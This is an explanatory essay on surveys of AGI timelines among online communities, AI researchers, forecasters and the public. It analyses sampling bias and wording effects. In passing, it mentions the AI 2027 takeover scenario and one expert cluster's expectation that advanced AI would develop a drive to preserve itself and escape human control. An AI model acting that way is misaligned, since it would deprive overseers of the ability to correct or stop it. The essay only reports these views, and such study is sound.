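| LessWrong census, 2024 | Singularity | 25–50% |
| AI Digest survey, around the start of 2025 | Every task, better and more cheaply than humans | 50–90% |
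| Effective Altruism Forum poll, late 2025 | Experts' intellectual tasks | At least 50% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy | 73% |

Some evidence suggests that these dates are settled views rather than guesses made on the spot. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores on tests of AI ability, such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI points out that the two predictions need not go together, because someone can expect high scores and still doubt that the tests measure progress towards HLMI. Americans' answers to the polls of autumn 2025 and spring 2026 were much less consistent. Asking members the same question twice, a few months apart, would be a better check.

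### How much members disagree

Members' forecasts vary widely. In early 2026, one participant on the Effective Altruism Forum gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and a 25% chance within two and a half. A few months earlier, another had commented on the Forum's poll that the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 was much less than 0.01%.

The sceptic argued that nobody yet has a correct theory of intelligence, and that it is very unlikely to turn out to be today's neural networks made a thousand times larger. They added that Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, François Chollet and Jeff Hawkins, all ambitious AI researchers, are each confident of a route to AGI, but their four routes are completely different. The sceptic also doubted that anyone could name a sensible median year. They had a website pick a random number of years between 1 and 275 and got 133, which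 gives 2158. A second try gave 2083. They asked why they should believe that their own guess, or anyone else's, would be more accurate.

That person is probably an outlier. Another commenter on the same poll had milder doubts, and thought 25 years "seems about right" while claiming no expertise. They didn't expect large language models to lead to AGI, and thought an alarming accident might cause a political backlash that slowed progress by a decade.

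Some people disagree about when AGI will arrive because they interpret the same evidence differently. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario about a rapid takeover by AI, had a median estimate of about 2031 for AGI when he discussed timelines with Ege Erdil. Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them was how far they thought rising test scores indicate progress towards AI that can replace people.

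Members also disagree about the order of events. The third question in the Forum poll was when the world would "get crazy", for example through unemployment above 20% in most countries. When the author compared each person's answers, respondents typically expected this about three years after AGI, while the author expected it six years before AGI.

These differences affect what members want to do. Among the AI safety leaders, people who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend). Those who expected it later leaned substantially towards spending less.

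### One person's uncertainty

A median also doesn't show how unsure each person is. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, is one of the best-known people with a short timeline. His forecast in January 2026 was a 10% chance of superintelligence by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195, and Lifland's was a 10% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2165, according to a commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*.

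The commenter offered these as evidence that the survey of leaders had understated the variety of opinion. Another participant objected that the survey's spread of 2031 to 2036 compares many people's medians, while Kokotajlo's range describes one person's uncertainty. Members of a group can have similar medians even if each of them thinks a much later date is quite possible.

In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2030 for a slightly easier milestone, AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He gave it a 28% chance of arriving during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next and 13% during the one after that. Even he saw a 24% chance that it would arrive later still, more than a decade away.

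Forecasts like these can also change quickly. Kokotajlo and Lifland both forecast when a company building AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Both men had previously moved some of their dates later.

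Some effective altruists think people should stop dividing themselves into camps with short and long timelines and instead hold "broad timelines", meaning forecasts spread over many possible years. Well-informed people from different fields have long disagreed, and anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that nearly all the others are wrong. The forecasters whom people quote for a single year mostly have wide ranges themselves. One long-standing effective altruist who makes this case has a median of 2038 for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away.

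That person does not have a short timeline as defined here, because 2038 was twelve years away, but they saw a one-in-five chance within five years and recommended that governments prepare for it. Someone with a median of 2035 counts as a believer, even if the rest of their forecast is nearly the same. At least a third of the Forum's voters chose 2032 or 2035, so the ten-year cutoff falls where the community's opinions are most concentrated, and small changes of mind could move many people across it.

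### Who answers and who is missing

None of these surveys drew a random sample. LessWrong has millions of visitors a year, but 279 people took its 2024 census. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 41% had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, and 27% had written a post that the site promoted to its front page. The organiser did not believe the 27% figure held for readers in general and attributed it to the kind of person who takes the survey.

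Such committed readers may not have shorter timelines than casual ones. Of the same respondents, 47% said they did not belong to the AI alignment community, which works on making AI do what people intend, and only 15% worked or studied in AI. LessWrong also has readers who come for the essays on reasoning and skip the posts about AI.

*Quick Polls on AI Timelines* expects a bias towards early dates because effective altruists who work on AI were probably more likely to vote. It therefore expects the median for the whole movement to be later than 2035 and the median for the movement's AI safety workers to be earlier.

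The survey of leaders drew the strongest criticism. One commenter said the organisers had chosen guests partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas, and guessed that those invited represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers accepted that an event on existential risk selects for people who take it seriously, but thought the critic had exaggerated how much the summit's reading list had influenced the answers. Another commenter pointed out that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to make a career of AI safety, and that people who worry mainly about the harms of present-day AI often call themselves AI ethicists and wouldn't go to such a summit. Given this selection, it is not very surprising that 73% of the guests had short timelines.

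The surveys also share respondents, so they don't independently confirm one another. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 26% considered themselves effective altruists and another 31% "sorta" did. For the Astral Codex Ten community, the figures were 33% and 38%. The same person could have taken the census, voted in the Forum poll and filled in the AI Digest survey, and so been counted three times in the table above.

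However, the LessWrong census may miss a large part of the communities. The 2025 Astral Codex Ten survey had more than twenty times as many respondents as the 2024 LessWrong census, but the results Astral Codex Ten highlighted as most interesting did not include any on AI timelines. Only 13% of its respondents called themselves rationalists or LessWrongers without reservation, and 12% called themselves effective altruists. Their views on AGI could be quite different from those of the few hundred people who took the LessWrong census.

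Even a perfect survey of members couldn't show what share of all believers belong to the communities, because it would leave out believers elsewhere. Comparing members' answers with public polls gives a rough estimate, but only for the weakest form of belief. By that standard, members are similar to Americans, about half of whom in autumn 2025 expected superhuman AI within five years, but seem unusual compared with Swedes. In 2023, 50–75% of LessWrong respondents had short timelines, about four to six times the 13% of Swedes who expected machines to do all jobs within ten years, though the Swedish question described a harder milestone. If there were one member for every 1,300 non-members, as in the invented example, that ratio would mean that less than 0.5% of all believers were in the communities.

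## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasters

Surveys suggest that most AI researchers do not believe in short timelines, although their forecasts have moved earlier since ChatGPT appeared. Researchers know the technology professionally, and most have little to do with LessWrong or effective altruism. Their disagreement suggests that understanding AI is not enough to lead someone to expect short timelines.

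### Early polls

Few researchers had short timelines in the oldest polls. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, and about 1% expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within ten years. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 5% of 123 participants expected machines to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence within ten years, and 41% said they never would. Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe both polls in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, along with a larger one they ran in 2012 and 2013.

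They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They called such AI "high-level machine intelligence", a term Katja Grace and colleagues later used for a much harder milestone. The table shows the median answers.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
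| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The typical respondent in every group saw about a 10% chance within roughly ten years, which is far from a short timeline. Attendees of the AGI conferences, who sent 42% of the replies, also strongly influenced the overall median of 2040. The medians for the other three groups were 2048 or later. Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised the AGI conferences, and attendees were more than twice as likely to reply as the most cited authors.

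The median AGI enthusiast also gave a 90% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within thirty years of reaching the first milestone, compared with 50% for the most cited authors.

In March 2016 the American Association for AI surveyed 193 of its fellows, who are senior scientists in the field, for Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI. It asked them a single question about superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, none expected superintelligence within ten years, 7.5% expected it in ten to twenty-five years, 67.5% expected it in more than twenty-five years, and 25% said never, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*.

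Stuart Russell was one of the fellows who chose "more than 25 years." He then co-wrote a reply to Etzioni, which argued that experts were worried about the risk. Russell was worried about superintelligence but did not expect it soon. A Forum commenter later listed him among the prominent outsiders who take near-term AGI seriously.

### Thousands of AI authors

The largest survey of researchers took place in October 2023. The organisers emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 replied, or 15% of those with working addresses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) combines 1,714 answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as machines that beat human workers at every task, into a forecast of a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was much later when the question was about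 occupations instead of tasks.

Grace and colleagues had run similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. The next table sets their results beside the LessWrong census.

| Year | AI researchers: 50% chance of HLMI | LessWrong: median date for the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | Later than 2060 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2043 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2040 |

In 2016 AI researchers and LessWrong readers gave similar dates. By 2022 LessWrong readers gave a date 17 years earlier than the researchers did, and a year later the researchers had closed more than half of that gap. LessWrong readers may have noticed the pace of progress before the researchers did. But the groups answered different questions, and LessWrong readers generally expect the singularity some years after AGI, so the real gap is probably larger than the table shows. The researchers also answered the 2022 survey between June and August, before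 ChatGPT came out, so a LessWrong census taken even a few months later would reflect different news.

A combined forecast doesn't show how many researchers had short timelines. An average of 10% by 2027 could mean that every researcher gave 10%, or that a tenth of them were certain and the rest ruled it out. Grace and colleagues, like Zhang and Dafoe before them, fitted curves to researchers' answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement.

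The average does set an upper limit, however. If a share of people each give at least 50%, they alone bring the average up to at least half that share. Therefore:

Share of people giving at least 50% ≤ 2 × average probability

At most 20% of the researchers can have given high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at least an even chance of arriving by 2027. A short timeline in 2023 means giving it at least an even chance by 2033. A straight line between the two published estimates puts the average probability for 2033 at 22%, so at most about 44% of the researchers had short timelines. The true share was probably much lower, because it could reach 44% only if everyone else gave HLMI no chance by 2033. In the LessWrong census of the same year, 50–75% of respondents had short timelines, though for an easier milestone that covered only intellectual tasks.

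Individual researchers gave a wide range of dates, and many knew they disagreed. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they differed from the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, 46% said a moderate amount and 10% said a lot.

Researchers also disagreed about what HLMI would lead to. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than humans at all professions would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance that they would exist within thirty years. Someone with these views could expect HLMI fairly soon and still think superintelligence was decades away.

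### Where researchers studied

Researchers' forecasts differed clearly depending on where they had studied. In the 2016 survey, which covered authors from two 2015 conferences, Asian respondents expected HLMI in about 30 years and North Americans in about 74. The gap had narrowed by 2023, but respondents with a first degree from Asia still expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Neither citation count nor time in the field had a significant effect.

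North Americans gave later dates than some other researchers in the survey. They would presumably have given the earliest dates if short timelines had reached researchers mainly through LessWrong, an English-language site whose community is strongest in the San Francisco Bay Area. The result is only weak evidence against that explanation, because many researchers who studied in Asia now work in the United States, and the survey doesn't show what anyone reads. Different attitudes to technology could also have hidden any influence from the forums.

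The survey's organisers had ties to the online communities. Several worked at AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group, and Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both close to effective altruism, funded their work. The organisers tried to keep these ties from affecting who replied by describing the topic in invitations only as the future of AI progress and by offering everyone $50.

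These precautions seem to have worked fairly well. Only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, so the sample can't have consisted mostly of people who spend their time debating timelines. But this also makes their predicted dates harder to interpret. A researcher can publish a paper on image recognition without having an opinion about when machines will do every job, and many respondents may have formed one while filling in the survey.

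The sample also underrepresented industry researchers. Grace and colleagues compared random samples of respondents and non-respondents, and industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. They found no sign that this changed the results much.

### What separates the experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or at least a year of professional experience in machine learning, two thirds of them academics. The experts fell into two clusters with different ideas of what AI is. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

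People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always turn it off, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. People in the other cluster expected advanced AI to behave like an agent, develop a drive to preserve itself, and perhaps escape human control.

The two clusters also differed in how much AI safety research they knew. Field asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. This is a basic concept in AI safety, but 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew it well were less likely to see AI as a mere tool.

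Field asked people when they wanted AGI to be built, but not when they expected it. Half wanted it soon or as fast as possible, and people who saw AI as a tool were keener on speed. These answers don't show their timelines, since someone can want AGI soon while thinking it is a century away.

The statement closest to a question about timelines was "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% agreed with it. Agreement had almost no connection with knowing the safety literature. Its correlation with familiarity with instrumental convergence was −0.14, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship, and chance could easily explain a figure that small. People who knew more about Markov random fields, an advanced topic in machine learning, were somewhat more likely to agree (0.28). If anything, then, people with more technical knowledge were less likely to think AGI was close.

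Respondents' views of current methods mattered more. Those who believed that existing approaches to machine learning could produce AGI were less likely to call it too far away (−0.31). Only 27% of respondents believed existing approaches could do so. On a five-point scale of agreement with this claim, AI safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29.

That may be the main disagreement behind the dates. A researcher who thinks AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet can see today's systems improve without bringing their date forward. But the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. The question about distance also measured worry, so someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks it will be harmless could agree that it is not worth worrying about.

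Field also had each respondent read one of four short texts, including one from *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near-term scenario. None of the texts changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result suggests that experts do not adopt the communities' views as soon as they see the arguments.

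### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey in which more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Superforecasters are people whose forecasts in tournaments have been unusually accurate. The experts are computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and in 2025 these four groups made very similar forecasts. Some of the policy specialists work for organisations close to effective altruism, so the experts are not all outside that movement.

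In Wave 8, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast when AGI would arrive. The definition was strict. AGI had to be a commercially available system that met two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. The standard is how well people did the job in 2025.
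- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the LEAP panel would agree that such a system existed, and the year they expected this to happen if it did. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes a dispute over whether the answers to an earlier LEAP question, about how panelists would vote, were probabilities. The main results come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

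| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI before 2100 | 80% | 80% | Not given |
| Year of AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | Not given |
| Year when AI succeeds at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task AI can do with 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |

The AGI years are conditional, so they make AGI look closer than the panelists really thought it was. To get an overall probability, we multiply:

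Chance of AGI by a given year = chance of AGI before 2100 × chance by that year if it arrives before 2100

The experts put the conditional chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 80% gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. The overall chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065, perhaps in the late 2050s. This is approximate because it treats the medians as one person's answers. Still, a typical expert gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039, which is far from a short timeline.

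In a survey a few months earlier, AI safety leaders gave a median of 2033, even though their definition included physical work. LEAP's definition was harder to meet in other ways, since AI had to beat a professional in the top tenth of every desk occupation and most of the panel had to agree that it had. I doubt those differences explain a gap of more than twenty years.

 The two groups seem to disagree about AGI itself, not just about how to define it.

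The public gave a later date than the experts on the software question, whereas the 2018 American survey found the opposite. LEAP found the same pattern in its first three waves in 2025, with the public predicting less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%.

The kind of question probably explains much of this reversal. Respondents can easily picture "machines that do almost everything better than people" and can give any date for it. When they forecast the length of the software tasks AI can finish, they start from a known figure, which was 1.5 hours when Wave 8 opened. YouGov's respondents were similarly cautious in spring 2026, when they judged AI one profession at a time and expected little improvement in ten years.

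The public's answers to the two software questions are hard to reconcile. They imply that the length of the longest task AI can do would double from 1.5 to 3 hours in about eight months, then take until 2037 to reach eight hours, which is less than one and a half more doublings. Some people may have expected progress to stall, while others may have guessed a decade because the task sounded difficult. LEAP's public sample also consists largely of especially engaged participants from earlier studies, and weighting them to match the population can't make them typical in every way.

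### How the forecasts have moved

LEAP's experts raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 between summer 2025 and spring 2026. Both surveys used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

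These are forecasts of impact, so they don't show whether anyone changed their expected date for AGI. Among the experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, had no new AGI date, but it covered what experts think rapid progress would lead to. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, compared with about 2% in the past two decades. That growth would be remarkable, but much slower than in a singularity. Voters in the Effective Altruism Forum's poll typically expected the world to "get crazy" about three years after AGI, so an expert and a Forum member could agree on a date for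 AGI and still expect very different futures.

Forecasts on open platforms have moved much closer to those of the online communities. Grace and colleagues note that on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the median date for the first general AI system fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. By that measure, the typical forecaster there now had a short timeline. But Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and people interested in general AI are more likely to choose that one.

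The volunteers who forecast 2025's AI progress had a median HLMI date of 2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, as a group they were about right on benchmark scores, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much AI would matter to the public. People who expect HLMI early may therefore be better at predicting the technology than at judging how much others share their interest in it.

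On 8 May 2026, while Wave 8 was still open, the research group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could do software tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% success. That was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two groups' forecasts.

Forecasts about mathematics were cautious too. Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics about 20 years after it could write a bestselling novel, which meant the 2040s at the earliest. In 2025 LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions. The most sceptical quarter gave 30% or less. In autumn 2026 AI systems solved several long-standing open problems, well before the date implied by the 2023 survey.

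Both the 2023 survey and LEAP's AGI question came before those results. Researchers' combined forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between summer 2022 and autumn 2023, and it may have moved again since. But people who think AGI needs more than today's methods might keep their dates and decide that mathematics was easier for AI than they had assumed.

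## Experiments on question wording and whether survey answers express a belief

In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey of Americans, the median respondent expected superintelligence in five years. Some LessWrong readers would have given the same answer, but they had probably read arguments for earlier and later dates, had a definition in mind, and would have answered similarly a month later. A survey respondent may never have seen the word "superintelligence" before reading the question.

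Public polls are the main evidence that belief in short timelines is common outside the online communities. If most of the answers are guesses, the polls show only that people will name an early date when asked to give a date.

### Opinions made up on the spot

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), by the political scientist Philip Converse, analyzed interviews that asked the same Americans the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. One question was whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business, and many people changed sides between interviews. If they had been gradually changing their minds, answers four years apart should have matched less well than answers two years apart, but they matched about equally well. Converse concluded that a small group held firm opinions and the rest answered more or less as if they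 were tossing a coin. An answer from someone who had no opinion before being asked is called a non-attitude.

Christopher Achen, another political scientist, argued in 1975 that much of this instability came from vague questions, which a person with a real opinion may interpret differently on different days. Questions about AGI can have both problems.

George Bishop and colleagues tested for non-attitudes more directly in a study published in 1980, by asking people in the Cincinnati area whether Congress should repeal the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which did not exist. About a third gave an opinion. Far fewer did when interviewers first asked whether they had one. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser got similar results with real bills that hardly anyone had heard of, and people seemed to guess from a bill's name what it would do. Someone asked about "superhuman AI" can likewise guess a plausible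 year from how fast chatbots have improved.

### How wording moves researchers' dates

Grace and colleagues built wording experiments into their surveys of AI researchers. They randomly assigned respondents to different versions of a question, so differences in the answers are unlikely to come from differences between the groups. The table shows the 2023 results.

| What the 2023 survey asked for | Years until AI reaches the milestone |
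|---|---|
| Every task: respondents fill in the years | 17 |
| Every task: respondents fill in the probabilities | 34 |
| Every task: both versions combined | 24 |
| Every occupation: both versions combined | 93 |
| Human level in the respondent's own research area, projected from progress so far | 19 |

The first four rows give the time until a 50% chance. In the first row, researchers stated how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. In the second, they stated how likely it was within ten, twenty and fifty years. Both sets of answers are points on the same probability curve, so a person with a definite forecast should give matching answers. Yet one wording produced a date twice as far away as the other, and the same wording produced the later date in both 2016 and 2022. The 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the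 combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023.

Question format also affects comparisons with the online communities. The LessWrong census asks for a year, so the fairest comparison is with the researchers who also filled in years. Their date was about 2040 rather than the headline 2047, which narrows the gap between the two groups. The 2018 American survey asked for probabilities by fixed dates. Researchers give later forecasts in that format, so it probably doesn't explain why the American public's forecasts were so early.

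The 69-year gap between the dates for tasks and occupations is harder to explain, but the two questions differed in more than one word. Before giving a date for all occupations, the researchers had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing the hardest case may have made full automation seem further away. Only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, which has exceeded sixty years in all three of their surveys. Adamczewski combines the two sets of answers instead of reporting the task answers alone, so the resulting date must fall between the two.

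### Five per cent or one in fifteen million

Question format made a far larger difference when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about human extinction. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that in a long forecasting tournament it ran in 2022, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median was 5%.

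In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample some examples of probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller than before. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

The follow-up changed the format and the examples at the same time. One forum participant suggested separating them by showing some people the lightning example as a percentage and others "1 in X" next to more ordinary odds, such as a die landing on five.

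AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the result does not undermine surveys of researchers. As far as its author knows, nobody has observed the effect again, and someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a weaker effect among the tournament's experts, who mostly had views beforehand, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. The critic who had raised the issue accepted this but pointed out that the effect could be a thousand times weaker and still change the risk estimates enormously. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

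The effect matters less for timelines. A person who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance of AGI within ten years might write 1%, but is unlikely to write 50%. The percentage format can therefore inflate a group's average without greatly increasing the number of people who appear to have short timelines.

Answers near 50% are hard to interpret for a different reason. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in 1999 that people sometimes write "50%" to mean that they have no idea. Belief in a short timeline is defined as an answer of 50% or more, so it includes anyone who uses the number that way. The median answer in the 2018 American survey was 54%, close to that threshold.

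### The disputed LEAP question

The first survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, which is close to AGI, AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and independently develops cures for cancer. Panelists forecast what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The experts' average was 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. The institute at first reported these figures as the chances of rapid and slow progress, although the question had asked about the panel's choices.

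Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that a forecast share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. For a panelist who forecasts the average outcome, the relationship is:

Forecast share choosing "rapid" = p × a + (1 − p) × b

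Here p is the panelist's probability of rapid progress, a is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b is the share that would choose it anyway. The same answer of 23% fits very different beliefs:

| Would choose "rapid" if it happened | Would choose "rapid" if it didn't | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

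Few panelists are likely to have worked this out in the middle of a long survey. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the text, footnote and questionnaire in the institute's own report each described a different question. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question.

By early December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP*. Both now gave the result as the average expert's forecast that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid". The institute defended the design on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but it can still count the panel's votes and score the forecasts against them. It also argued that its main findings rested on several other pieces of evidence, and the critic who analysed the error accepted this argument.

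Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI handled about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could make coffee and unload a dishwasher. Progress didn't stall in any scenario, so a panelist who expected it to could only choose "slow", and reading three ambitious futures might have raised everyone's expectations. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. Another defender argued that panelists would have favoured "slow" more heavily if they had found it too ambitious. Bouchard answered that nobody can rule out a wording effect by testing only one version of a question, whatever the result.

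The 23% result is still weak evidence that the average expert did not expect something close to AGI by 2030. A panelist who thought rapid progress more likely than not would have answered 23% only if they expected most of the panel to choose another scenario even after rapid progress happened. But nobody can convert the result into a probability. LEAP's 2026 question about AGI avoided this problem by asking for a probability, although the answer still depends on what each panelist expects the others to say.

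### Terms that respondents define for themselves

Respondents to the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey had to supply their own definitions. Someone who took "general" in "artificial general intelligence" to mean "useful for many things" could reasonably have thought in 2023 that ChatGPT nearly qualified.

Forecasts for AGI can be several years earlier when the definition is easier to meet. In December 2023, Metaculus users expected a weak version of AGI in 2026 and a demanding version in August 2032. The public's median forecast was that AGI was two years away, or about 2025, which is close to the Metaculus date for the weak version. Many Americans may have expected roughly the same progress as these forecasters but used "AGI" to mean something less advanced.

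Misunderstandings could also lead people to give later dates. Many Americans think human-level intelligence requires emotions, and they might expect AI to take a long time to reach it. But the institute asked its questions just after a chatbot had become famous, so definitions that are easy for AI to meet were probably more common than hard ones.

Another result from the survey suggests that some respondents tended to agree with whichever position was in the question. When the institute asked about support for government regulation that slows AI development, 71% supported it, but when it asked about opposition, 37% were opposed. These figures add up to 108% before counting undecided respondents.

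### Inconsistent answers within one poll

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults in late October 2025 how likely five predictions about AI were to come true "at some point in the future".

| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% |
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% |
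| AI will help solve problems like curing cancer and stopping climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% |
| AI will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control | 25% | 38% | 63% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% |

Since 61% and 64% add up to 125%, at least 25% of respondents thought it likely both that AI would never surpass human intelligence and that it would match people at every intellectual task. These views could both be true, because AI could match human intelligence without surpassing it. More strangely, at least 24% thought AI would never surpass human intelligence but would become too intellectually advanced to control.

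Respondents who answered "somewhat likely" may have meant only "I can't rule it out", in which case the answers conflict less. The "very likely" answers may not conflict at all, because the 22% and the 25% who gave them could be entirely different people. Everyone who gave inconsistent answers could therefore have chosen "somewhat likely" for at least one of the predictions, and these respondents seem the most likely to have been guessing.

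A majority rated each of the five predictions likely, whether it was wonderful or terrible. The published results also show no "not sure" answers for this question, although 17% and 13% chose "not sure" on the two preceding questions. In mid-2026, YouGov (2026) again found majorities agreeing with most of five statements, some favourable to AI and some critical. This is weaker evidence of careless agreement, because a person can consistently believe that AI might relieve suffering and that it doesn't know what love is.

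The October 2025 poll also contained an experiment on a subject that people had firmer opinions about. YouGov asked a random half of the sample whether they approved of demolishing the East Wing of the White House to build a ballroom. The other half got the same question with a quotation from President Trump praising the project. Approval was 26% in both halves, and disapproval was 57% without the quotation and 59% with it. The quotation made almost no difference, presumably because most respondents already had an opinion of Trump.

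### Experts are inconsistent too

Wording affects researchers' answers as well as the public's, so it isn't a reason to dismiss only the public's. AI Impacts lists inconsistent predictions among the main weaknesses of its surveys. It keeps several versions of its questions for that reason, and tests them on people who think aloud as they answer. Someone who holds a vague belief, such as that AI will overtake us fairly soon, can also give inconsistent answers.

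The public also gave early dates in American surveys in 2018, 2023 and 2025. Different organisations ran these surveys, using different definitions and formats, so the result is not a fluke of one sample. But a consistent bias in how people answer could produce the same pattern as a real belief. In Converse's data, national totals hardly moved between interviews even though many individuals switched sides, because the switches cancelled out. The three AI surveys polled different people, so they can't show whether any one person would give the same answer twice.

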